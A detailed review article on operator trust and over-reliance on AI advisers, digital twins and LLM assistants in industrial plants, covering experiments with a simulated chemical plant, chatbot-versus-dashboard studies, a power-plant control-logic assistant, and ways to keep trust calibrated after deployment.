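Whether an explanation supports or challenges the AI's answer may matter more than its length. Most explanations only support it. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced inappropriate reliance partly by having the AI argue against its own advice when users' trust was high. Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations*, a page of design guidance, also recommends showing one argument for an AI's output and one against it. It warns that such remedies can backfire and advises designers to test them with the intended users.

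*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested software that predicted what a person would probably choose and then explained how the AI's choice differed. For the bleaching twin, such an explanation might read: "You may want to keep the present dose because brightness is steady, but the pulp that entered an hour ago contains more lignin." In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw these explanations became better at making decisions on their own than those who saw explanations of the AI's choice alone, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

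That experiment measured skill rather than reliance, but skill matters for catching errors, because operators must reach the right answer before they can stick to it over a wrong prediction. One-sided explanations could weaken this skill over the years if operators read them instead of reasoning for themselves.

However, explanations that include an alternative do not always help. Both kinds of explanation in the diabetes experiment were also contrastive, and they still persuaded people to accept wrong advice. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* that studies of contrastive explanations have had inconsistent results.

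The results may be inconsistent partly because the experiments contain different kinds of error. An explanation can expose an error only if it includes something the user can check, such as a reading from a sensor that the operator knows is dirty. If the sensors are clean but the mill has switched to a wood that was not in the bleaching twin's training data, the forecast could be far off even though the readings are correct. The explanation might list inlet brightness as the main reason for the recommended dose, and the operator would find nothing wrong with that reading.

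## What happened when an AI adviser was tested in a simulated chemical plant?

In a simulated chemical plant, people advised by an AI dealt with two fairly simple faults faster than people without the advice. In a harder scenario with a flood of alarms, the advice made almost no measurable difference. The people who had it also seemed less aware of what the plant was doing. Researchers from the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their partners ran the experiment with 92 participants, most of them chemical engineering students. They described it in several papers, whose accounts of the results do not always match.

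### The plant, the faults and the four set-ups

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A pump draws methanol out of a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to keep up the pressure. If too little nitrogen arrives, the pressure drops. Air can then get in and form a flammable mixture, and in the worst case the tank implodes.

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a desk with three screens. The middle one gave an overview, the left one showed detailed diagrams of the plant's six sections, and the right one held the alarm list and support tools. The researchers gave the plant 80 alarms so that it could produce nuisance alarms and alarm floods.

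Every participant faced the same three faults in order of difficulty, each in a session of 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Failed pressure control.** The automatic system stops regulating the nitrogen, and the operator has to set the flow by hand.
- **Failed nitrogen supply.** The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile reduce the pump's power so that the pressure drops less.
- **Failed cooling.** A temperature controller fails and manual control does not work either. The operator has to call the supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair. Many alarms go off at once.

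Participants first watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training. Their average age was 25, and the group included a few doctoral candidates and professors. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | All alarms white | On paper | No |
| **2** | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| **3** | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
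| **4** | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each group had one more form of support than the group before it, so comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of the adviser.

### How the adviser worked

The adviser combined two models. The first was an influence diagram, a network that links measurements, possible faults, decisions and their costs. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*) built it from expert knowledge, mostly physical equations such as the gas law relating the tank's pressure to the gas inside it. The diagram used current readings to forecast the tank's state for each of the next ten minutes. It therefore did much the same job as a digital twin of the tank, though the plant itself was simulated.

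The diagram detected faults by checking for contradictions. With the controller on automatic, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour. If the flow was far lower, the diagram searched for a fault that would explain the mismatch. In the second scenario, it first diagnosed a controller fault, then changed the diagnosis to a nitrogen supply fault when the mismatch persisted after ten seconds.

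To choose an action, it calculated the expected utility of each option:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of an outcome × utility of that outcome)

The sum covers every outcome in the diagram, and a costly outcome has a negative utility. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an accident this expensive has a 20% chance if the operator leaves the controller on automatic and a 1% chance if the operator sets the flow by hand. The expected loss is then $200,000 under automatic control and $10,000 under manual control, so the adviser would recommend manual control.

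The diagram could only recommend ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model then proposed an exact value, such as 5.6. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Here the reward was higher the closer the process stayed to its targets.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard against bad values from this second model, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The adviser displayed an exact value only if it fell within the diagram's range, and otherwise displayed the range alone. This catches a value that disagrees with the diagram, but if the diagram identified the wrong fault, its range could also be wrong, and a value inside that range would pass the check.

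The adviser's output appeared in a suggestion box that named the fault, listed its likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure. Participants often saw it before the first alarm. Modelling the whole plant would have been too much work, so the researchers modelled the tank for the first two scenarios and built a smaller model for the third. The adviser was therefore designed for the same faults that participants faced in the test.

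### Faster responses, except in the alarm flood

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the simulator logs of 87 participants. The table shows how the group with the AI adviser performed compared with the group that had the same screens but no adviser.

| Measure | Pressure control | Nitrogen supply | Cooling and alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to first action** | Shorter | Shorter | No clear difference |
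| **Time to clear the low-pressure alarm** | Shorter | Shorter | Does not apply |
| **Number of alarms** | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| **Severity of the outcome** | No clear difference | Less severe | No clear difference |
| **Share of participants who failed** | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Of 34 comparisons between these two groups, 15 were statistically significant. About two would be expected by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. But some of the 15 overlap. For example, the papers' rating of "overall performance" is mostly the recovery time sorted into three classes. Another result is ambiguous because Amazu and colleagues report "higher accuracy" with the adviser in the second scenario but define accuracy as a squared error, so a higher number would mean a worse setting.

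The adviser did not clearly change how many participants failed, so it seems to have helped people do sooner what most of them would have done anyway. Participants with the adviser could start work before an alarm sounded, so an earlier alarm without advice might have saved some of the same time.

In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. Abbas and colleagues plausibly suggest that the adviser didn't help more because its recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to keep adjusting the setting while they dealt with everything else. Participants' settings also strayed further from the advice than in the simpler scenarios. The researchers suggest letting the software make such adjustments once the operator approves, or leaving them to the operator, but they did not test either option on participants.

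The researchers also trained a model to recognise from the logs when a participant was heading for failure, so that software could offer to step in. It was 95.8% accurate in the alarm flood. However, they used data from participants who had failed to identify which of the model's states meant failure, so it may be less accurate with new people.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the adviser mainly when operators don't have time to follow the ordinary procedures. This recommendation fits the results of the first two scenarios poorly and those of the third even worse, because the alarm flood in the third put participants under the most pressure and the adviser helped them least there. However, each of these two groups had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

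Colouring the alarm list by priority, a much simpler change, did appear to help in the flood. Fewer participants let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm with the coloured list than with an all-white one (p = 0.034). This is weaker evidence than the speed results because it is one of 31 comparisons between those two groups. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference in any scenario.

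### Did awareness rise or fall?

Abbas and colleagues compared the performance, workload and situation awareness of people with and without the adviser. They report 47 participants, but their groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48, the figure in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' paper. In the abstract, they say that the adviser increased awareness and reduced workload, but in the introduction they warn that it may reduce awareness and lead to over-reliance. Together, the two papers' results fit the warning about awareness better than the claim in the abstract.

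| Claim | Measure | Result with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Workload fell** | NASA-TLX questionnaire | Less frustration, but no significant difference overall |
| **Workload fell** | Heart rate | Slightly lower, at the border of significance |
| **Awareness rose** | SART self-ratings | No significant difference |
| **Awareness rose** | Correlations among people who had the adviser | Higher SPAM scores for those who accepted more of its advice |
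| **Awareness fell** | SPAM questions during the task | Significantly lower scores |
| **People over-relied** | None | The researchers planted no wrong advice |

The correlations cannot show that the adviser raised awareness, because they include only people who had the adviser. People who understood the plant well may have found the advice easier to follow. The heart-rate result comes from 31 people and fell clearly short of significance in one of the two statistical tests.

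The SPAM result also has a flaw, because some of the scores measure different things in the two groups. A researcher asked three questions during each scenario and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5, but the first two questions differed between the groups. According to Amazu and colleagues' description of the experiment, people without the adviser had to say which alarm to check first and why the low-pressure alarm had gone off. People with the adviser had to say what its message was about, and whether it was clear what to do and why.

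The third question, which was the same for everyone, asked what would change in the system as a result of what the participant had just done. People with the adviser scored lower on it too, assuming that the score labelled "intervention" belongs to this question. This is the best evidence that awareness fell, but it is not conclusive, because whoever scored the answers could see which group the participant was in.

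Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people understand a fault better when they work through the full procedure, though it takes longer. The procedure for low tank pressure has two steps for finding the cause, two for correcting it and two for checking the result. The adviser had already found the cause, so participants could go straight to the correction without looking at the readings behind the diagnosis.

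Both papers call this over-reliance, but the experiment did not test whether people would follow the adviser when it was wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated its control values as the best available and measured how far participants strayed from them, so someone who never questioned the advice would have scored best. Adding a fourth fault that the adviser misdiagnosed would have shown which participants still checked the plant.

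### Procedures first, AI when time ran out

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that many participants with access to the AI adviser relied on the on-screen procedures instead. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time to follow a procedure properly. Several did not notice its suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps of the advice and failed to solve the problem.

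Other participants tried to follow the procedure and the AI together and thought that the two contradicted each other. They decided the AI was unhelpful and stopped using it. Often there was no real contradiction, because the AI was giving a shortened version of similar steps. Someone still checking the valve in step one of the procedure could easily mistake an instruction to change the nitrogen flow for a different plan. Marking the AI's recommendation inside the procedure, as "steps 1 and 2 done, now step 3", might prevent this, though the researchers did not try it.

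The logs show that people with the adviser opened fewer procedures than the comparison group in the first scenario, but not measurably fewer in the second or third. In their description of the experiment, Amazu and colleagues infer from falling ratings of the procedures that participants came to rely more on the AI as the scenarios got harder. The logs show no such shift. The ratings also fell in the groups that had no AI, so the difficulty of the last scenario is a simpler explanation for the drop.

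Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at six participants and found that those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, while the one who knew it least preferred the AI. One participant, P30, used the on-screen procedures, did not follow the AI and failed, but still rated trust in the AI higher than P32, who had followed it. The researchers think P30 had concluded that the AI's advice would have worked. Participants answered the trust questions only after all three scenarios, so this rating may reflect how P30 felt after failing more than why P30 had ignored the advice.

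### The blue button and other interface faults

The researchers corrected many faults after a usability study, but some remained or recurred in the main experiment. In an early version of the interface, the emergency button had the same colours as another control, and a participant pressed the emergency button by mistake. The researchers made it blue, but the button for closing a plant diagram was also blue, and during the experiment a participant trying to close a diagram pressed emergency shutdown instead. Amazu and colleagues recommend giving such buttons different colours and shapes and placing them well apart.

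At first, participants had no button for accepting the adviser's suggestions, so they could not tell the system they had seen one. Some became so frustrated that they went back to the procedures. The researchers added a button that was purple while a suggestion was active and turned white when clicked. Participants were calmer with the button but often forgot to click it, so the number of clicks is a poor measure of how much advice they followed.

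The wording of alarms and procedures also caused problems. Some participants misread the name of an alarm and opened the wrong procedure. Some procedures included a wait without saying how long it should be, and under time pressure participants were tempted to act at once. Participants also complained that they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added a message at the end of each test. Amazu and colleagues advise using identical names on the screen and in the procedures, stating waiting times in minutes, and having the right procedure open when the operator double-clicks an alarm.

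They also recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator asks for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. This might protect operators' awareness, but it could remove the early warning that probably produced much of the gain in speed. A compromise would be to announce the suspected fault immediately and show the recommended action only when the operator clicks to see it.

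### What students can tell us about operators

The participants had known the plant for about an hour, and in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues they rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average. An experienced operator would probably recognise a low nitrogen flow without help, so the adviser would save them less time. An early warning should still be useful, because even experienced operators cannot act on a fault they have not noticed.

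The interface faults are the findings most likely to apply to professional operators, because two blue buttons are easy to confuse even for someone who knows chemistry. Professionals who know the screen well would press the wrong button less often, but they use the screen every day, and a mistake would shut down a real plant.

Professionals might also be more reluctant than the students to give up their procedures for an AI. The students preferred procedures they had only just learned, and operators may have used theirs for years. But an operator who understands the reason for each step should more easily see that a shortened procedure does not contradict the full one.

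The effect on awareness is the hardest to predict. Students who skipped the procedure had little other knowledge of the plant to draw on, so the adviser may have reduced their understanding more than it would reduce a professional's. But they used it for less than an hour. An operator who used it to diagnose faults for several years could get out of practice, and new operators who trained with it might never learn to diagnose faults themselves.

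## Are conversational assistants better than dashboards for plant data?

People find a single fact faster and with less effort by asking a conversational assistant than by searching a dashboard. For harder decisions, assistants have shown no clear advantage in speed or accuracy, and people may check an answer less carefully when it is written fluently. The experiments tested managers, students and people with experience of AI, not control-room operators.

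### What an assistant adds and what it hides

A conversational assistant uses a large language model to answer questions typed in ordinary language. An operator could ask the bleaching twin, "When did brightness last drop this fast, and what dose did we use?" instead of scrolling back through weeks of trends. The survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026) explains that the model can also translate a goal such as "reduce energy consumption without slowing production" into variables and limits for the twin, answer follow-up questions, and report what changed afterwards. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang, Groll and Sin (2026) connected a language model to a commercial process simulator, partly so that inexperienced users could run it from plain-language instructions.

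*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the language model works from text, so other software has to choose some of the twin's data and put it into words, for example by filling in a template. On the reactor test rig that Lim and colleagues built, the software adds current readings to whatever the operator asks, such as whether "it is safe to increase reactor power". The operator may not see which sensors and hours the answer is based on. A stuck brightness sensor shows up as a suspiciously flat line on a trend display, but an operator who reads only "Brightness averaged 87% overnight" has no sign of the fault.

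The model can also get the numbers wrong. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (Messi, Pärn and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors during the development of an assistant for a building at New York University Abu Dhabi. At first, the language model compared air-quality readings with published limits. It once reported a pollutant at 0.64 parts per million, safely below a limit of 0.8, when the reading was 1.25 and the limit was 0.102. After the developers told it to cite a source for every limit, it invented another limit. They then moved the comparison into ordinary code and used the model only to explain the result.

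Links to the underlying records make an answer easier to check, but people do not always check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers and another in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

### Three tasks for 134 managers

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo et al., 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard in an online experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Most were responsible for production, but they were not control-room operators. Each participant used one of the two interfaces, both of which gave access to the same year of synthetic factory data. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so a current one might do better.

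Everyone completed three tasks in the same order:

- **Lookup:** find the day in May when the factory consumed the most.
- **Comparison:** decide which cutting machine would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle, and name a second choice.
- **Assignment:** send a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three different machines, based on 16 pieces of information.

The table gives the chatbot's result first and the dashboard's second. The workload figures are approximate because they come from ratings grouped into five-point bands.

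| Measure | Lookup | Comparison | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workload (0–100)** | 14 and 34 | 23 and 34 | 40 and 51 |
| **Time in seconds** | 81 and 118 | 209 and 181 | 380 and 339 |
| **Accuracy (0–1)** | 0.93 and 0.86 | 0.87 and 0.83 | 0.47 and 0.50 |

Chatbot users reported a lower workload in every task, though their advantage shrank from about 20 points to 11. They were clearly faster and more accurate only in the lookup task. The differences in speed and accuracy could be due to chance in the other two tasks and in all three combined.

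The paper's results are more favourable to the chatbot than its discussion. The chatbot still had a workload advantage in the hardest task, and its estimated accuracy advantage in the lookup task was 2 to 13 percentage points in the main analysis. According to the discussion, however, the workload advantage disappeared as tasks became harder, and accuracy did not differ reliably in any single task.

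Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot saves people from learning their way around a dashboard, while a dashboard keeps many values in view when a decision depends on all of them. Chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. But the tasks came in a fixed order, so dashboard users may instead have caught up in the second task because they had learned the screen by then. Operators already know their screens, so a chatbot would probably save them less time than it saved these managers in the first task.

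Copying the task wording may also have made the chatbot look faster. Of its 64 users, 29 pasted at least part of a task's wording into the chat, and they finished about a minute faster per task on average than those who did not. During a process upset, an operator has no written question to copy and has to work out what to ask.

The accuracy scores for the two harder tasks measure how closely answers matched the researchers' own ranking of the machines, and answers that differed from it may also have been reasonable. The data also ended at a fixed moment, so nobody had to watch a changing process while typing.

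After each task, participants rated how likely they would be to act on the interface's information alone, after a colleague's second opinion, and after checking it with another analytical tool. The first two ratings did not differ reliably between the chatbot and the dashboard. Chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to act after checking with another tool (p = 0.009), a result the researchers call exploratory. The ratings measured only intentions, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone followed a wrong answer.

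### An assistant for a building twin

Messi and colleagues tested their finished assistant with 85 volunteers, mostly students. Forty-two used a conventional digital twin of a building, with a dashboard and a 3D model. The other 43 used a version with a chat assistant, suggested questions, and charts and views that changed to suit the question. Both groups looked up the worst air-quality readings, found the dimensions of a ceiling light and two doors, and identified a faulty sensor.

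| Outcome | Conventional | With assistant | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median total time** | 947 s | 641 s | 0.003 |
| **Workload (0–100)** | 40.4 | 24.7 | 0.003 |
| **Accuracy (0–1)** | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.065 |
| **System Usability Scale (0–100)** | 66.9 | 74.1 | 0.078 |

The researchers tested four outcomes, so they corrected the p-values and required each to be below 0.05. Time and workload met this criterion, but accuracy and usability did not. Accuracy and usability may still have improved, because a study of this size could reliably detect only medium or large differences.

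The faster times could have other explanations. The researchers recruited the conventional group first and the assistant group a few days later, rather than assigning people at random. They also excluded about half the responses in each group, mostly because they were incomplete. The conventional version showed hourly averages, while the assistant version showed six-hour averages. For the seven-day air-quality task, that meant 168 values in the conventional version but only 28 in the assistant version, so the extremes may have been easier to find with the assistant.

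The gains were largest for the dimensions task, where the share of participants who said they had fully completed it rose from 69 to 93%. In the conventional version, people struggled to find the mode for selecting objects in the 3D model, and a clearer button might have closed some of the gap. Complaints from assistant users included that the chat lost track of the conversation and needed very specific wording. They liked seeing charts beside the answers, which fits the recommendation by Figliè and colleagues to combine the two interfaces. The bleaching assistant could answer a question about an earlier drop in brightness by opening the trend for that day, so the operator could inspect the readings too.

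### Do people check what a chat assistant tells them?

The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tested reliance directly, because six of the AI's 20 verdicts were wrong. The group that saw the verdicts without any explanation kept more of its own correct answers than the groups that saw explanations on a dashboard or in a chat.

| Measure (0–1) | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
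| **Agreement with the AI** | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| **Accuracy** | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, mainly because they accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts. But people with the chat assistant scored barely above the 0.70 they would have got by accepting every verdict. When their own answer was correct and the AI contradicted it, they abandoned it nearly nine times in ten.

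It is less certain that the chat was worse than the dashboard. The study compared the three groups together and reports no separate comparison of the chat and the dashboard. With only 19 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the difference between 0.29 and 0.11 could be due to chance.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice and explanations. They over-relied on the AI with both a dashboard and a chat interface, and more so when a language model ran the chat. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people think they understood the AI better than they did.

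The drone scores are weak evidence about a plant. The participants had experience with AI, but they were reviewing past alerts rather than running a system. The researchers had also chosen the alerts so that the AI's stated confidence did not predict its errors. A bleaching operator who knows the plant could catch more errors, but would have less time to check during an alarm flood.

A mill could test the risk on a simulator by giving operators the same wrong recommendations through a chat and through trend displays. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making users match the AI's claim to a particular trend before they confirm an action. They have not tested this step, and it would slow operators down during an upset.

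### GE Vernova's assistant at two gas power plants

GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and their control systems, limits what the language model does. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that helps staff investigate alarms and trips (automatic emergency shutdowns). A turbine's controller runs tens of thousands of small logic blocks, and tracing a trip back through them by hand can take hours.

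The assistant uses a map of these blocks and the signals between them. The map does not predict the process, so it is not a digital twin, but a twin's assistant could work the same way. All the software runs on a server inside the plant because site rules forbid sending the data out. The software cannot change the control system.

The developers replayed a trip from October 2025, which began with a signal called L86CBPS_F_A. A request goes through four steps:

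1. **Classify the request.** The user asks what produces the signal. Simple rules match common phrases to one of eight types of request, such as tracing a signal back to its causes. If no rule applies, the language model picks a type or marks the request as unsupported.
2. **Identify the signal.** Software looks up the name. If the name does not exist, the assistant reports that and stops. If it could mean several components, the assistant lists them and asks the user to choose. One block name occurs in more than 150 places in a single controller.
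3. **Retrieve the evidence.** Fixed software follows the connections back from the signal. It stops at set limits and records whether they cut the search short.
4. **Explain the evidence.** The language model describes the retrieved logic in words. It cannot alter the diagram that the user sees with the answer.

The logic showed that the signal could come on if a valve was not in its commanded position and two other conditions held. This was only a possible cause of the trip, so a separate tool then checked the recorded measurements. The command to the valve had dropped from 100 to 40 while its measured position stayed near 97, so the valve had not moved.

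The explanation can be wrong even when the retrieved logic is right. In this example, the language model described signals with names such as TNK14HR1 as tank level and pressure indicators, possibly because "TNK" resembles "tank". In the standard numbering of protective devices, 14 stands for an underspeed device, so these signals are more likely to be speed settings.

### Why the developers dropped two prototypes

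The first prototype used an AI model that reads images to reconstruct the control logic from a 6,979-page printout. Only about half the connections it reported were real. It copied 75% of the equations correctly in a 100-page sample but only 36% in the whole document, so the sample greatly overstated its accuracy. Most pages were not diagrams, and the model lost connections that continued from one page to the next. The developers then learned from controls engineers that the original software could export the logic directly. Loading that export took less than ten seconds, while processing the printout had taken 3.1 hours.

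In the second prototype, a language model planned each search itself. Fu and Gabriel compared it with the fixed procedure on 40 computer-generated questions, asking each three times. Another language model scored the answers for correctness, giving the planning model 85% and the fixed procedure 94%. The planning model was also slower, with a median response time of 14.2 seconds compared with 4.8 for the fixed procedure. The slowest 5% of responses took at least 108.6 seconds with the planning model and at least 12.7 seconds with the fixed procedure.

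The planning model also retrieved different evidence when someone repeated a question. On average, two runs had 61% of their combined items in common, and occasionally the model answered without retrieving anything. The fixed procedure found the same items every time. If the search keeps changing, operators can infer little from one good answer about the quality of the next.

### Refusing, asking and operator trust

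An assistant that answers every question gives operators no sign of where its competence ends. If it refuses to predict tomorrow's output but reliably traces signals, operators can learn to trust it only for tracing. If it asks which component the user means, it avoids giving a convincing answer about the wrong one. Refusals and clarifying questions should both help calibrate trust, but neither protects against a faulty sensor or a mistake in the wording of a supported answer.

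Clarifying questions could also raise trust without good reason. *Is That Clear?* (2026) proposes that the exchange itself may make people believe a language model has understood them better, and so change how they rely on its answer. An operator who has just picked the right valve from a list may check the assistant's explanation less carefully.

Fu and Gabriel do not report testing operators' trust or reliance, or measuring whether the assistant shortened their response times. Site rules keep usage records inside the plants, and the only field example is the replayed trip. Researchers could first ask operators to diagnose several past trips, put a wrong explanation beside the correct diagram in some of them, and count how often operators notice the error.

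## What keeps trust accurate after the system is installed?

Operators' trust in a digital twin can be accurate in the first month and wrong a year later, because engineers update the model, the plant changes and operators get out of practice. Keeping trust accurate requires checking the errors that operators report, telling operators when the model changes, and letting them practise without the twin. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from short trials. European law will require human oversight of some high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but this requirement will probably not cover many of the systems that advise plant operators.

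### What pulp operators wanted to report

Operators often know things that are missing from the model's inputs, for example that the wood chips are wet or that nobody has cleaned a sensor. In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 pulp operators to design a screen for reporting such information. The software would forecast the pulp's Kappa number, a measure of remaining lignin, 90 minutes ahead. The operators interviewed had already used an AI interface with a feedback function, and it had not been a success.

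The researchers interviewed five operators, went through paper sketches with six, and had three newcomers try a clickable prototype for about 45 minutes each. Some operators took part in both the interviews and the sketch sessions.

In some of the sketches, operators would rate the forecasts. They doubted that anyone would keep doing this for long, and one objected, "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI." They also disliked a competitive points table, because the whole shift works towards the same goal.

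They preferred a forecast that they could change. An operator would drag an action onto the graph, such as a longer cook, or a condition, such as wetter chips, and immediately see a new forecast. The software would store the same entry as a label for its training data, most of which has none. The final design also lets operators:

- mark part of a forecast as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, and attach a comment or the sensors concerned
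- choose between several models, one of which might suit wet chips better
- read colleagues' earlier comments beside the forecasts they refer to
- see whether the model has improved as a result of feedback.

The three testers were generally positive. One said that operators "guess a lot" today and could use the graph to test their ideas. But the prototype had no working model, so nobody corrected a real forecast or learned whether correcting one would help. The researchers asked about trust only in interviews.

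Letting operators choose the model is the most doubtful part of the design. Hashmati and colleagues expect operators to use inaccurate models less and less, until better ones replace them. This works only if operators choose models for their accuracy. They may choose the model whose forecast they agree with, or abandon one that is mediocre in most weeks but the best in a wet spring.

### Checking a report before the model learns from it

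A comment shows that an operator disagreed with a forecast, but not whether the operator or the forecast was wrong. Someone has to check this before the comment becomes training data, and Hashmati and colleagues do not say who. A process engineer could do it by comparing each comment with the laboratory result and the maintenance log.

| What was wrong | How the engineer can tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
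| **A sensor** | It disagrees with the laboratory sample | Clean or repair it, and leave the model alone |
| **The model** | Its forecasts miss whenever the chips are wet | Add data on wet chips and retrain |
| **The operator's expectation** | The laboratory result matches the forecast | Keep the model and tell the operator |

Developers could easily forget the last case because it doesn't improve the model. But it gives the operator a reason to trust the twin more in that situation, so it helps calibrate trust as much as correcting the model does.

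Operators also change the results by acting on the forecasts. Suppose the bleaching twin predicts a brightness of 86%, the operator adds chemical, and the pulp comes out at 88%. The forecast may have been right for the old dose, but a program that compares only the two numbers will record an error of two points. Retraining on many such records could make a good model worse. The log therefore has to include the operator's action and the twin's forecast for the new dose.

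### Why slow retraining weakens the link

The what-if graph can respond immediately because it changes only the model's inputs. Learning from a comment takes longer because the laboratory result has to arrive, an engineer has to check the comment, and the new version of the model has to be trained and tested before anyone installs it.

If an operator's comment takes hours or days to affect the forecasts, the operator may be off shift by then and the mill may be running different wood. Even if the next forecasts are better, the operator cannot tell whether the comment was the reason. A single comment among thousands of records may also make no visible difference. This is a problem because the operators interviewed by Hashmati and colleagues were willing to give feedback only if they could see that it had an effect.

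The delay can also distort trust. An operator who reports bad forecasts for wet chips on Monday may assume by Wednesday that engineers have fixed the problem, and follow the next bad forecast. A colleague may keep rejecting those forecasts for weeks after engineers do fix it.

Retraining after every comment would shorten the delay, but the model would also learn from mistaken comments and could behave differently on every shift. It would be safer to show operators the status of each comment. For example, the screen could show, "Your report of 3 May was included in the version installed on 9 May. Average error with wet chips fell from 2.1 to 1.4 points." Operators would then know when to revise their opinion of the twin, and for which conditions.

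### When a better model makes experience misleading

Operators learn when to overrule a model by remembering where it went wrong. An update can move the errors somewhere else, so that an operator's experience of the old version becomes a bad guide to the new one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

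Suppose the old bleaching twin was right in 90 cases out of 100 and made all ten errors during grade changes. The operator learned this, chose the dose by hand during grade changes and got those ten cases right, so all 100 ended well. The new version is right in 94 cases. It corrects nine of the ten old errors but makes five new ones during steady running. It is therefore right in 85 of the 90 cases the old version got right, a compatibility of 94%.

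An operator who keeps the old habits will now follow the five new errors, so only 95 cases will end well. The result has dropped by five points even though the model has improved by four. In an online experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that such updates can make people and an AI perform worse together, despite the AI being more accurate on its own.

Operators would eventually notice the new errors, but with only a few decisions per shift this could take months. A mill can shorten that time by announcing each update in the control room and listing the conditions in which the advice has changed most. ISA-101 already calls for companies to review screen changes before making them, and they could treat model changes the same way. The same applies to small recalibrations that software makes automatically after detecting drift.

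If the screen shows how many of the last 50 forecasts were right, that number will mostly reflect the old version for some time after an update. Engineers could run the new version on past grade changes and show that result instead, provided they leave those grade changes out of its training data. Otherwise the displayed result will overstate how accurate the new version's forecasts will be.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

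*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the main difficulty with training. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do so. They also lose some of their knowledge of the process, because people build up that knowledge by applying it and seeing the results.

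Bainbridge noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that their successors could not be expected to have the same skills. In a mill, this problem would appear years after a twin was installed, as the experienced operators retired. The last irony she described is that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

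*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) suggests that pilots' thinking skills fade more than their manual skills when they fly with automation. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

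If bleaching operators are similar, they will still know how to change a dose by hand after years with the twin, but they may be slower to work out why the pulp is dark or to suspect a faulty sensor. They need those diagnostic skills to catch the twin's errors, so losing them can cause over-reliance even if the operators' opinion of the twin stays the same.

### Practising with a faulty adviser

Plants already train operators on simulated faults such as failed pumps and stuck valves. But if the twin gives correct advice in every exercise, operators also learn that they need not check it.

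Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested training that included failures of the decision aid. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Those who had experienced failures of the aid in training later checked more, but not all, of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it had checked especially little.

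This supports practising with a faulty adviser, but the evidence is limited because the study tested only 24 people in a laboratory, soon after training. The effect could wear off during months of good advice, so operators would probably need to repeat the exercise.

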